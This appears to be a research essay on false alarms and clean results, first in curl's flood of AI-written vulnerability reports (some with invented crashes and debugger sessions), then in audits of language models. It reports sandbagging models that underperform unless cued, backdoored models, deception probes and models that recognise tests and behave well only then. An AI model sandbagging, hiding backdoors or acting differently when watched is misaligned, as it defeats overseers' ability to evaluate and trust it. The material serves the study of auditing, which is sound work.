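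*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a team of seven maintainers who received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took between a few hours and several days and usually involved more than one person. Only a small fraction of the reports identified real vulnerabilities, meaning faults an attacker could exploit.

Some AI-written reports were complete inventions. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, shows one that described a crash and included a session from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The crash never happened, the faulty function didn't exist, and the debugger session was made up. The report appeared to contain a witness, but nobody else could run it, which is necessary for a witness to count.

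Stenberg tried several defences, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped only a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for bug reports. In its notice, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

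The reports soon became much better. Stenberg told etn.se (*New problem*) that this was mainly because the AI tools had improved, and that countless other projects had seen the same change. This suggests that ending the payments wasn't the main cause. But the number of reports also grew. By May 2026, Stenberg counted more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2026). In October, about ten a day arrived for a while (Stenberg, 2026, weekly mail of 24 October).

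If each report takes only four hours to assess, ten a day would fully occupy five people. Accuracy doesn't reduce this load, and Stenberg observes that better reports take longer to process. Surveys of what percentage of false alarms people will tolerate don't measure this problem, because a team can be overwhelmed even if every report is true.

Curl next began requiring people to submit vulnerability reports of low or medium severity publicly, so that anyone can help assess and fix them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). More than 90% of past submissions had been below high severity.

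### What a witness settles

In November 2026, curl received 45 vulnerability reports at once from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, each came with a reproducer, which is a witness that the maintainers can run, and many included a suggested patch. The maintainers classified them as follows:

| Verdict | Reports |
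|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The share of false alarms depends on what the reports are taken to claim. Of the 45 reports, 4 (9%) were false as claims that curl has a bug, which would meet Google's limit for code review, but 40 (89%) were false as claims that it has a vulnerability. A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves, but somebody still has to judge whether an attacker could benefit. In an earlier scan, according to a post by Stenberg quoted by the blogger Tsai, three of five supposed vulnerabilities were false alarms because curl's documentation already mentioned the behaviour.

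The patches also needed checking. Stenberg found that the change proposed in the completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

Witnesses are still valuable because maintainers can run one to check whether the fault exists, instead of working it out from a long description. If the reported crash was invented, they find out immediately. They then have more time for questions that only people who know the project can answer, such as how serious the fault is and how to repair it safely.

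### When a missed fault costs more

Some people suggest that Stenberg should just ignore AI-written reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replies that many describe real problems, and that ignoring them would leave curl's users vulnerable. The same reasoning applies more strongly to software in aircraft. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the cost of missing a real fault and c the cost of investigating an alarm. An investigation is worthwhile if

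pL > c

If missing a fault costs a thousand times as much as an investigation, a team should investigate every alarm even if 99% of them are false.

By this rule, Google's limit of 10% looks far too strict for any serious fault. But the rule leaves out trust. A programmer who stops trusting a tool may stop reading its reports, including the true ones. The rule also assumes that whoever investigates the alarm would suffer the consequences of the fault. When Coverity's engineers showed customers serious memory errors, some shrugged and said the program would crash and somebody would call.

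*Implementing and Executing Static Analysis using LLVM and CodeChecker* (Horváth, Kovács et al., 2024) distinguishes critical software, where catching every error matters more, from everyday bug-finding, where false alarms must be rare for developers to take the reports seriously. If 10 of the last 11 Astrée alarms at Airbus were false, the false alarm rate was 91%. Google would have switched the tool off, but the Airbus engineers needed to resolve every alarm to complete their proof. Google can also fix an online service quickly and cheaply after release, which an aircraft manufacturer can't do for planes in the air.

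Facebook combined the two approaches for security faults. Its analyser Zoncolan produces a full list of alarms for security engineers, who accept more false ones because finding vulnerabilities is their job. Ordinary programmers see comments only from the checks that have proved most reliable. Less certain alarms about new code go to an on-call security engineer. Over six months, Zoncolan caught 211 severe faults in new changes and another 122 through the full list, a kind of list that Facebook's other developers had ignored.

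## How often do model audits raise false alarms?

Nobody knows how often model audits raise false alarms, because most tests of auditing tools have included no harmless models. When researchers have included harmless models, auditors have often flagged them. If real faults are rare, even a fairly low rate of false alarms would make most alarms false.

### A game with harmless models in it

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five language models, of which two were sandbaggers and three were harmless. The sandbaggers did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a particular cue. A blue team, which didn't know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers.

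The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the harmless models. It also wrote that the only model fit for deployment was the one that turned out to be the missed sandbagger. Flagging all five models without looking at them would have given two correct answers. (An accusation counted towards winning only at 90% or more, so the team probably exaggerated its confidence.)

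The red team had trained distracting habits into two of the harmless models, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that do nothing so that it looked larger. The blue team expected a model of that size to perform better, so it found the mistakes suspicious. AI agents that read the test transcripts made similar errors. One noticed that a harmless model had scored 49.9% on a science test and suggested that the model was aiming for a score that looked neither weak nor strong.

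The blue team's white-box tools were linear probes trained to recognise deception. On many tests, the probes gave clearly raised scores to the sandbagger that the team missed. But they also responded to double negatives and repeated answer options, and they scored one harmless model high relative to a small set of ordinary conversations. That difference disappeared when the researchers later compared the model with a larger, more varied set. Partly because of such problems, the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them and ignored a correct warning.

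In phase two, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Its method was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question and measure how much the model's score on that test improved. The missed sandbagger improved so much that the team now identified it. The team also became less suspicious of one harmless model, but it wrongly cleared the sandbagger it had caught before, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five. It had run out of time to try the method on the one test where that model underperformed. Later experiments suggest that the method would have worked there, but some false alarms would have been hard to avoid, since one harmless model gained 10 percentage points on the science test from a single example.

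Taylor and colleagues say that the game provides no quantitative guarantees, since it involved one blue team and only ten models, including those in a practice round. In the practice round, the team flagged none of the three harmless models, which had no distracting habits. In the main round, it flagged all three harmless models, but the red team had designed those to look suspicious. The overall result of three false alarms among six harmless models therefore doesn't suggest a rate of 50% for ordinary models.

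### Why most alarms can be false

Coverity and Google set limits on the share of reports that are false. Researchers who test auditing tools usually publish a different number, the share of harmless cases that the tool flags. From here on, "false-alarm rate" means this second number, which can be low even when nearly all of a tool's reports are false.

Suppose an investigator agent tests 10,000 hypotheses about hidden behaviour, and 1 in 100 is true. Its detection rate is 50% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. It flags 50 of the 100 true hypotheses and 990 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 50 of its 1,040 alarms, or about 5%, are real. In general,

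share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of hypotheses that are true, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. To meet Google's limit of 10% false reports, this agent would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,800.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on π, which nobody knows for real models. In the sandbagging game, two of the five models had the fault, which puts π at 40%. At that value, 77% of the same agent's alarms would be real. A tool can therefore look reliable in a test with many faulty models and still raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, if faults are rarer there.

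Testing many hypotheses on one model makes at least one false alarm almost certain. If an agent tests 50 false hypotheses about a harmless model, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%.

A second tool can help. Each alarm multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by d/f, which is 5 in this example, so one alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 5:99. An alarm from a second tool with the same rates raises them to 25:99, a probability of 20%. This assumes that the two tools make mistakes independently, but in the sandbagging game, the red team's distracting habits caused false alarms from both the probes and the agents that read transcripts.

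### The rates that researchers have published

Few published false-alarm rates come from unmodified models, and AuditBench provides none. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) comes closer, with a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings and checks whether they affect the model as a backdoor trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

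Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested an agent that checks models after customers have trained them further on their own data. The agent could read that data and question the model from before and after the training, but it had no white-box tools. It audited eight harmful and five harmless models 20 times each, and gave a risk score from 0 to 10 in each audit. A threshold that flagged one of the 100 audits of harmless models caught 56.2% of the audits of harmful models, but raising it enough to clear that one false alarm reduced the share caught to 6.2%. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same audits, so the false-alarm rate on new models could well be higher.

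Pooling audits made the agent more reliable. A second agent that reviewed ten audits and gave a final score caught 49.4% of the harmful cases without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of audit, in which people with AI assistance judged whether a researcher had sabotaged an experiment. The next table applies the formula above to all three tests.

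| What the auditor examined | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real if 1 case in 100 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that may have a backdoor | 87.8% | 0% (0 of 13) | 100%, or 4% if the true false-alarm rate is 21% |
| Models trained further by customers | 56.2% | 1% | 36% |
| Records of research projects | 51% | 31% | 1.6% |

The range in the first row is wide because only 13 clean models were tested. Testing a few hundred would give a much more useful estimate, and clean models are easier to obtain than models with planted behaviours.

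Researchers usually choose a probe's false-alarm rate and then measure its detection rate. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, compares probes with other monitors at a 1% false-alarm rate. The chosen rate holds for a new model only if that model's harmless activations resemble those used to set the threshold. In the sandbagging game, one harmless model's activations did not resemble them.

The choice of threshold can also greatly affect how many deceptive runs a probe catches. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979, which means that a random deceptive case scores higher than a random neutral one about 98% of the time. It caught 56.8% of deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. At the 2% rate, a harmless conversation of 100 turns would set off at least one false alarm 87% of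 the time if the errors were independent.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector on clean models. It sets the threshold with 50 harmless prompts and measures false alarms on 50 others. The false alarm rates were low, but they are per prompt and don't show how often a whole audit would wrongly flag a clean model.

Shenoy and colleagues say the introspection adapter is especially likely to report behaviours that a model doesn't have when it is applied to the unmodified base model. They also tried an adapter on the two sandbaggers from the game. It mentioned sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag. A single mention is weak evidence because it only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. The difference over hundreds of responses could be convincing, but only if the rate for models that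 don't sandbag reliably stays near 15.8%.

Researchers can measure some audits' false alarms without a harmless model. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) examines audits that look for the kinds of questions a model gets wrong more often. The researchers shuffled which answers counted as mistakes, so any pattern the audit then found had to be false. On one benchmark, the audit still found a pattern in 9.8% of the shuffled datasets. Requiring the pattern to appear again in held-out data reduced this to 3.7%. The researchers could repeat the shuffle 50,000 times because each repetition was a quick calculation. Repeating an investigator agent's whole audit even a hundred times would take far longer.

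### What a witness changes

The agent with 50 real alarms and 990 false ones would raise far fewer false alarms if it had to find a prompt that triggers a fault before reporting it. Suppose it finds one for 40 of the 50 real faults, and also reports 10 of the 990 false ones because it misjudges the model's response. Then 80% of its reports are real instead of 5%, while its detection rate falls from 50% to 40%. These numbers are invented, but the improvement would be large whenever the agent rarely finds prompts that seem to trigger false faults. Microsoft's scanner takes a similar approach, returning a ranked list of possible triggers that anyone with the model can try.

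The witness has to show the fault that the report claims. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong auditor can manipulate even a harmless model into giving a harmful answer. Such an answer doesn't show that the customer's training made the model dangerous. Running the same prompt on the model from before that training would help show whether it did.

Some of the agent's false alarms were also debatable. One supposedly harmless model, trained on text in Kashmiri, sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. Whether that is a fault depends on the specification. Giving the agent more tools made it better at finding such borderline cases, which partly explains why more tools didn't always improve its results.

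A belief or an intention may lack a simple witness. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers give an activation oracle one of a model's activations and ask whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. They ask with the options in each order, in case the order affects the answer, and compare how strongly the oracle favours each word. The result is a score, but there is no prompt that a sceptical reader could run to see the belief.

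Intent is hard to judge even from a whole conversation. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructs its deception monitor that a false statement isn't automatically deceptive and that a true one can be. The monitor may report deception only if the evidence clearly distinguishes it from an innocent explanation. This rule prevents some false alarms, but the monitor will miss deception that looks like an honest mistake.

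An auditor who reports sandbagging claims that the model could have done better and that it failed on purpose. Only the first claim can have a witness, such as a prompt that gets the model to solve a problem it had failed. Taylor and colleagues expect auditors to have great difficulty telling deliberate underperformance from ordinary underperformance in real audits. An auditor can often replace a claim that lacks a simple witness with a narrower claim that has one. For example, instead of "the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it," the auditor can claim that "the model deletes the file when this sentence is missing from the prompt" and show this with a pair of prompts, one with the sentence and one without.

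### False alarms and false assurances

Investigator agents must also decide how far to trust their tools. Some evidence on how language models do this comes from audits of ordinary code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions to check for vulnerabilities, along with notes from a static analyser. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations, using 916 pairs of functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Some notes were true, while others were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing.

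True notes barely improved accuracy, but false assurances made some models much less accurate. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when given false assurances about them. Two other models lost 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower any model's accuracy. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions when given false alarms, up from 67% with true notes, apparently because it looked for the check and found it.

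The models seem to have accepted the assurances without checking them. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms 80% of the time and false assurances 28% of the time. But when Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check each claim against the code, it refuted about as many false assurances (76%) as false alarms (79%). Showing it the refuted claims before the audit raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model gained only 6 points, which could be due to chance. Telling deepseek-chat within the audit to treat assurances as unverified initially produced a gain of 18 points, but most of that gain disappeared on new functions.

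Liu and Gao tested only code, so these results may not carry over to investigator agents with noisy white-box tools. If they do, an agent may be too quick to accept a reading such as "no sign of deception". A separate agent could check whether the tool detects deception in a similar case where the model is known to deceive.

False alarms may do more harm in model audits than they did in this experiment. A model can refute a false alarm about code by pointing to the line that contains the check, but a network has no such line to show whether a feature indicates deception. The AuditBench agent wasted time on false leads from its tools, and the blue team in the sandbagging game never found a principled way to tell suspicious improvements from innocent ones.

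### Who pays for an alarm?

If 5% of alarms are real, investigating one is worthwhile when the harm from missing a fault would be more than about 20 times the cost of the investigation. That is likely for a serious fault. But the developer pays for the staff time and the delayed release, while users and bystanders may suffer much of the harm from a missed fault. The developer therefore has an incentive to dismiss more alarms than the public would want.

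When a company checks its customers' models, a false alarm can deprive an innocent customer of a model they have paid for. Egler and colleagues therefore require that audits don't disrupt legitimate use. They concede that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, attackers could still often evade their agent.

If a model is retrained after an alarm, how much a false alarm matters depends on whether the training does any harm. Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on correct answers to tests of dangerous abilities, so that the tests show what the models can do. One correct answer per test was enough to remove the sandbagging in both of their models. A model that wasn't sandbagging may just get a better score, so nobody has to decide which models are sandbagging. They warn that real sandbaggers may be harder to fix than models trained to respond to a cue. The training also needs examples from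 the right test. Training the narrower of the two sandbaggers on other tests didn't help, and for a fault such as a secret loyalty, an auditor may not know which examples to use.

Ignoring a correct warning can do far more harm than investigating a false one. If a developer had followed the blue team's advice after phase one, it would have held back three harmless models and released a sandbagging model that the probes had correctly flagged.

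## How much does a clean audit lower the probability of a hidden fault?

The value of a clean audit depends on how often the audit detects a fault when there is one. At the detection rates published so far, a clean result lowers a 10% probability of a hidden fault only modestly, to roughly 5% to 8%.

### Bayes' rule for a clean result

Let π now be the probability of a fault before the audit, with d and f still the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A faulty model gets a clean result with probability 1 − d, and a harmless one with probability 1 − f. Bayes' rule then gives

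P(fault | clean) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

The AuditBench agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Suppose these are detection rates, there are no false alarms, and 100 of 1,000 models have a fault. At 51.3%, the audit clears about 49 faulty models and all 900 harmless ones, so a clean audit lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 5%. At 22.2%, it clears about 78 faulty models, and the probability falls to about 8%.

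False alarms make a clean result less informative, because the audit clears fewer of the harmless models. The people who looked for sabotage in records of research projects had a detection rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. A clean verdict from them would lower a 10% probability of a hidden fault only to about 7%. An audit without false alarms would need a detection rate of 91% to lower it to 1%.

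Nobody knows π, the probability before the audit that a new model has a hidden fault, and people who disagree about it will still disagree after the audit. With a detection rate of 51.3%, a clean audit lowers a starting estimate of 50% to 33%.

### Why success on a benchmark is only a stand-in

An AuditBench run always ends with ten guesses, but in a real audit the agent could report nothing. To limit false alarms, it would have to leave out its less certain guesses, including some correct ones, so its detection rate would probably be lower than its success rate on the benchmark.

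Repeating the audit helps less when some kinds of fault are much harder to find than others. If the detection rate is 50% and the runs are independent, ten clean runs make a fault extremely unlikely. But suppose the 50% is an average over two equally likely kinds of fault, one that the agent finds in 90% of runs and another that it finds in 10%. The first clean run nearly rules out the easy kind, but each further run will usually miss the hard kind again. The next table starts from a 10% probability of a fault and assumes no false alarms.

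| Clean runs | Probability of a fault, if every fault has a 50% detection rate | Probability of a fault, if half have 90% and half have 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.9% |

The average of (1 − d)^k over different faults is never less than (1 − average d)^k, so treating k runs as independent always makes the result look at least as good as it is. AuditBench's behaviours differed widely in how easy they were to find. Changing the tool or the agent between runs should help more than repeating the same run, provided the new combination misses different faults.

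### Fault seeding

Software testers faced the same problem long before anyone planted behaviours in language models. Around 1970, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed estimating the number of undiscovered faults in a program by adding some on purpose. If testers who don't know where the added faults are find s of the S seeded faults and n natural ones, the estimated number of natural faults is

N = n × S / s

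Suppose testers find 10 of 20 seeded (deliberately planted) faults and 6 natural ones. They seem to find half of all faults, so the program probably had 12 natural faults, of which 6 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by tagging some fish and checking what share of the next catch has tags.

Twenty seeded faults give only a rough estimate. If testers find 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 27% to 73%, which would put the number of natural faults between about 8 and 22. The formula is also uninformative for a clean audit, because when n is 0 it estimates zero natural faults whether the testers found 1 of the seeded faults or all 20. The share of seeded faults they found can still serve as the detection rate d in Bayes' rule.

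Both uses assume that seeded faults are as easy to find as natural ones. If natural faults are half as easy to find, the 6 found in the example are a quarter of the total, so 18 remain hidden instead of 6.

For software, the evidence on this assumption is mixed. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared real faults with two kinds of artificial ones. Faults made by small automatic changes to the code, such as replacing one operator with another, were about as easy for tests to detect as real faults. Faults that people had inserted by hand seemed harder to detect. Artificial faults can also be much easier to detect than real ones. Astrée found every textbook error in its part of the Juliet collection, while three popular analysers together found 4.5% of the real bugs in a set of Java projects. This comparison is indirect because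 the tools and languages differed.

Planted behaviours in language models are probably too easy for white-box tools to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models further trained on narrow data, such as documents stating a false fact. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first few tokens of unrelated text. When they added the difference to the model's activations, it wrote text resembling the narrow training data. An auditor could therefore learn what the training was about without guessing a relevant prompt. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed these traces.

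A fault that arises during a model's normal training, among trillions of tokens about everything else, may leave no such trace. This fits the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, in which three white-box tools did not help predict behaviours that nobody had planted. But training a model to conceal a planted behaviour can make it harder to find than an accidental fault. An auditor can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

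### What 3,000 clean tests show

An auditor can also sample prompts and count failures, without planting any behaviours. If n independently sampled prompts produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This "rule of three" approximates the exact calculation, which requires 2,995 prompts without a failure to show a rate below one in a thousand.

A model that passes 3,000 clean trials could still fail about a million times in a billion uses. To show that it would fail at most about once in a billion uses, the auditor would need three billion clean trials.

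Clean trials are even less informative about a specific rare fault. If a fault appears on one prompt in a million, 3,000 random prompts have a 0.3% chance of triggering it. If the probability that the fault exists was 10% before the trials, passing them all lowers it to 9.97%.

The rule also requires the trials to resemble real use. A phrase that triggers a fault might occur in one test prompt in ten million, but once somebody posts it online, thousands of people may try it on the same day. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives such changes in the inputs as a main reason to care about failures that seem too rare to matter.

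A clean audit does not lower the probability of a hidden fault if the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them, because faulty and harmless models then both pass every time. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, considers current AI systems fully aware that they are being evaluated. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score on one evaluation rose from 0% to 8% when researchers used steering to suppress the model's recognition of tests. Applying the rule of three to the original score would have given a false bound, however many trials there were.

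### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A sample with no failures can't distinguish a failure rate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested methods that might. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and fed them random tokens from simple distributions. They counted it as a failure when the model chose one particular token as its next word. They ran each model on more than four billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

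Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution q in which failures are more common than in the real distribution p. Each failure on an input x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, if a trigger word occurs in one real prompt in a million, an auditor can put it in half of the test prompts and count each resulting failure as 1/500,000. The estimate is right on average only if the auditor can find inputs that cause the failure.

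The other group needs no such inputs. Its best method records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 activations into more than four billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. The resulting estimate can be wrong because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other.

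Both groups of methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates. However, Wu and Hilton point out that searching for inputs must fail in some cases where an estimate is easy. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length output, finding an input that produces a given 256-bit hash is infeasible. Yet anyone can estimate the probability of that hash as 2^−256 by treating the output as random. In principle, an auditor could therefore estimate the risk of a fault without finding an input that triggers it.

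*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest outputs, because it never finds an input that produces them. In an audit, that zero would look like a clean result. The paper's own method breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. It takes a sample of activations through a series of thresholds, at each one discarding the activations below it and making varied copies of the rest. If one in ten activations passes each of six thresholds, the probability of passing all six is one in a million, and the method can estimate it without waiting for a one-in-a-million event.

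This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The method that recombines activations could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error for a catastrophic fault.

These experiments differ greatly from an audit of a deployed model. Their inputs were random tokens and their outputs were single words, whereas a harmful plan may take thousands of words and several actions.

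### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-sized Claude models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their method relies on the fact that a prompt may have a measurable chance of producing a harmful answer even if it has never produced one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a specific harmful answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The researchers can calculate this in one pass, even if it is far too small for the answer to turn up in a sample.

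They calculate this probability p for each test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). The scores of the riskiest prompts tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−4. Along this line, each tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent, so the riskiest prompt's forecast probability is 10^−2 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1 for 100,000.

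When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. It can also forecast the chance of at least one failure among n prompts,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which may be high even if every single prompt is nearly safe. With a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it is 63%.

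The forecasts assume that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when that assumption is false. A secret trigger would also defeat the method. If none of the test prompts contains anything like the trigger, their scores can't be used to predict what happens on a prompt that does.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC wants to estimate such risks from the network itself. Compact proofs of a model's accuracy became useless when they had to assume that the unexplained errors combined in the worst possible way. ARC's heuristic explanations don't require this assumption. The estimate treats two quantities as independent unless the explanation gives a reason to think they are related. The resulting estimates lack the certainty of a proof, but they might be close to the truth.

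The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how an explanation of a network could reduce the number of samples an auditor needs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. An auditor could establish this with about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18.

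The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a hidden trigger made them all true at once, the probability could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. ARC responds that such a connection always has a cause in the network's structure, and that a good explanation would include that cause. The explanation could be as large as the network and unreadable to people, since only an algorithm has to use it.

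ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A hundred good answers would then be evidence about only those hundred inputs, so good test results wouldn't justify trusting the model on other inputs.

The newest results are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights over random inputs, without running the networks. Their algorithm describes the distribution of the activations by its averages, its covariances and a series of corrections for how far it departs from a normal distribution, and calculates how each layer changes this description. For instance, if the input to a ReLU unit follows a standard normal distribution, the unit's average output can be calculated without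 sampling as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, the best version of its estimation method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial units, but the experiments used ReLU units. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as N samples take, it sometimes came within 30% of probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N, where sampling would almost always return zero.

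This algorithm doesn't track the structure that a network learns in training, and a hidden fault would be part of that structure. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that even matching sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning learned structure into a better estimate. They plan to record the structure as training creates it, because cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled so that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

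Christiano, who now leads ARC, thinks it has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC's research can't supply a number for an audit report until some of it works on trained language models.

### How far should anyone rely on interpretability?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been among the more hopeful about interpretability. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* argued that training could give AI systems a tendency to deceive people and seek power, and that this is hard to confirm while nobody can detect deceitful thoughts in a model. According to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*, Amodei set the company a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

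Even if Anthropic meets this goal, a clean result may leave considerable doubt. The best published detection rate on AuditBench, 59%, already counts as "most" of the planted behaviours, and a clean audit at that rate lowers a 10% probability of a hidden fault to 4.4%. A 90% rate would lower it to 1.1%, but no published test has come near that rate for faults that arose by accident.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough for robust guarantees, according to comments quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. Nanda used to believe that interpretability could make safeguards highly reliable. The idea is attractive because a deceptive model can tell testers what they want to hear, while faking its internal calculations seems much harder. But Nanda now thinks that people who argue this way hold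 behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools make errors, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, since the deception could be in the other 1%.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends spending less on mechanistic interpretability. It argues that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of a model's unusual cases, where many of the risks are. This is a strong objection to relying on summaries of what a model does. It applies less to ARC's explanations, which needn't be short, or to a probe that only has to detect one kind of behaviour.

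Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose behavioural tests find half of all faults, white-box tools find a fifth of those the tests miss, and neither raises false alarms. If the probability of a fault is 10% before the audit, clean behavioural tests lower it to 5.3%, and a clean white-box result lowers it further to 4.3%. If the white-box tools find only faults that the tests would have found anyway, the probability stays at 5.3%.

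Nanda expected reading a model's written reasoning to be more useful than interpretability for checking the first very powerful systems. Since then, models have begun to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. As written reasoning becomes less useful for checking models, white-box tools become more valuable even if they are no more accurate, because they may be the only remaining way to detect some faults.

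## How should an audit report state the risk that remains?

A reader can work out the remaining risk only if the auditors state what they looked for, where they looked, how often their methods find that kind of fault, and what would make the result out of date. Engineers who write software for cars and aircraft have had to make such statements for decades. AI developers have started to do the same, but their summaries still rely heavily on phrases like "we found no evidence".

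### How software engineers record what a tool did not establish

MISRA C is a set of guidelines for writing C in cars and other safety-critical systems. Since 2012 it has labelled every rule "decidable" or "undecidable". The rule against `goto` is decidable, because a tool only has to look for the statement in the code. The rule against reading a variable before the program sets it is undecidable, because the answer can depend on the path a run takes. If a correct tool finds no `goto`, there isn't one. If it reports no reads of unset variables, it may have proved that there are none or just failed to find one, and a reader who sees the "undecidable" label knows to check which. MISRA C also has "directives", such as the requirement to trace all code to documented requirements, which no tool can check from the code alone.

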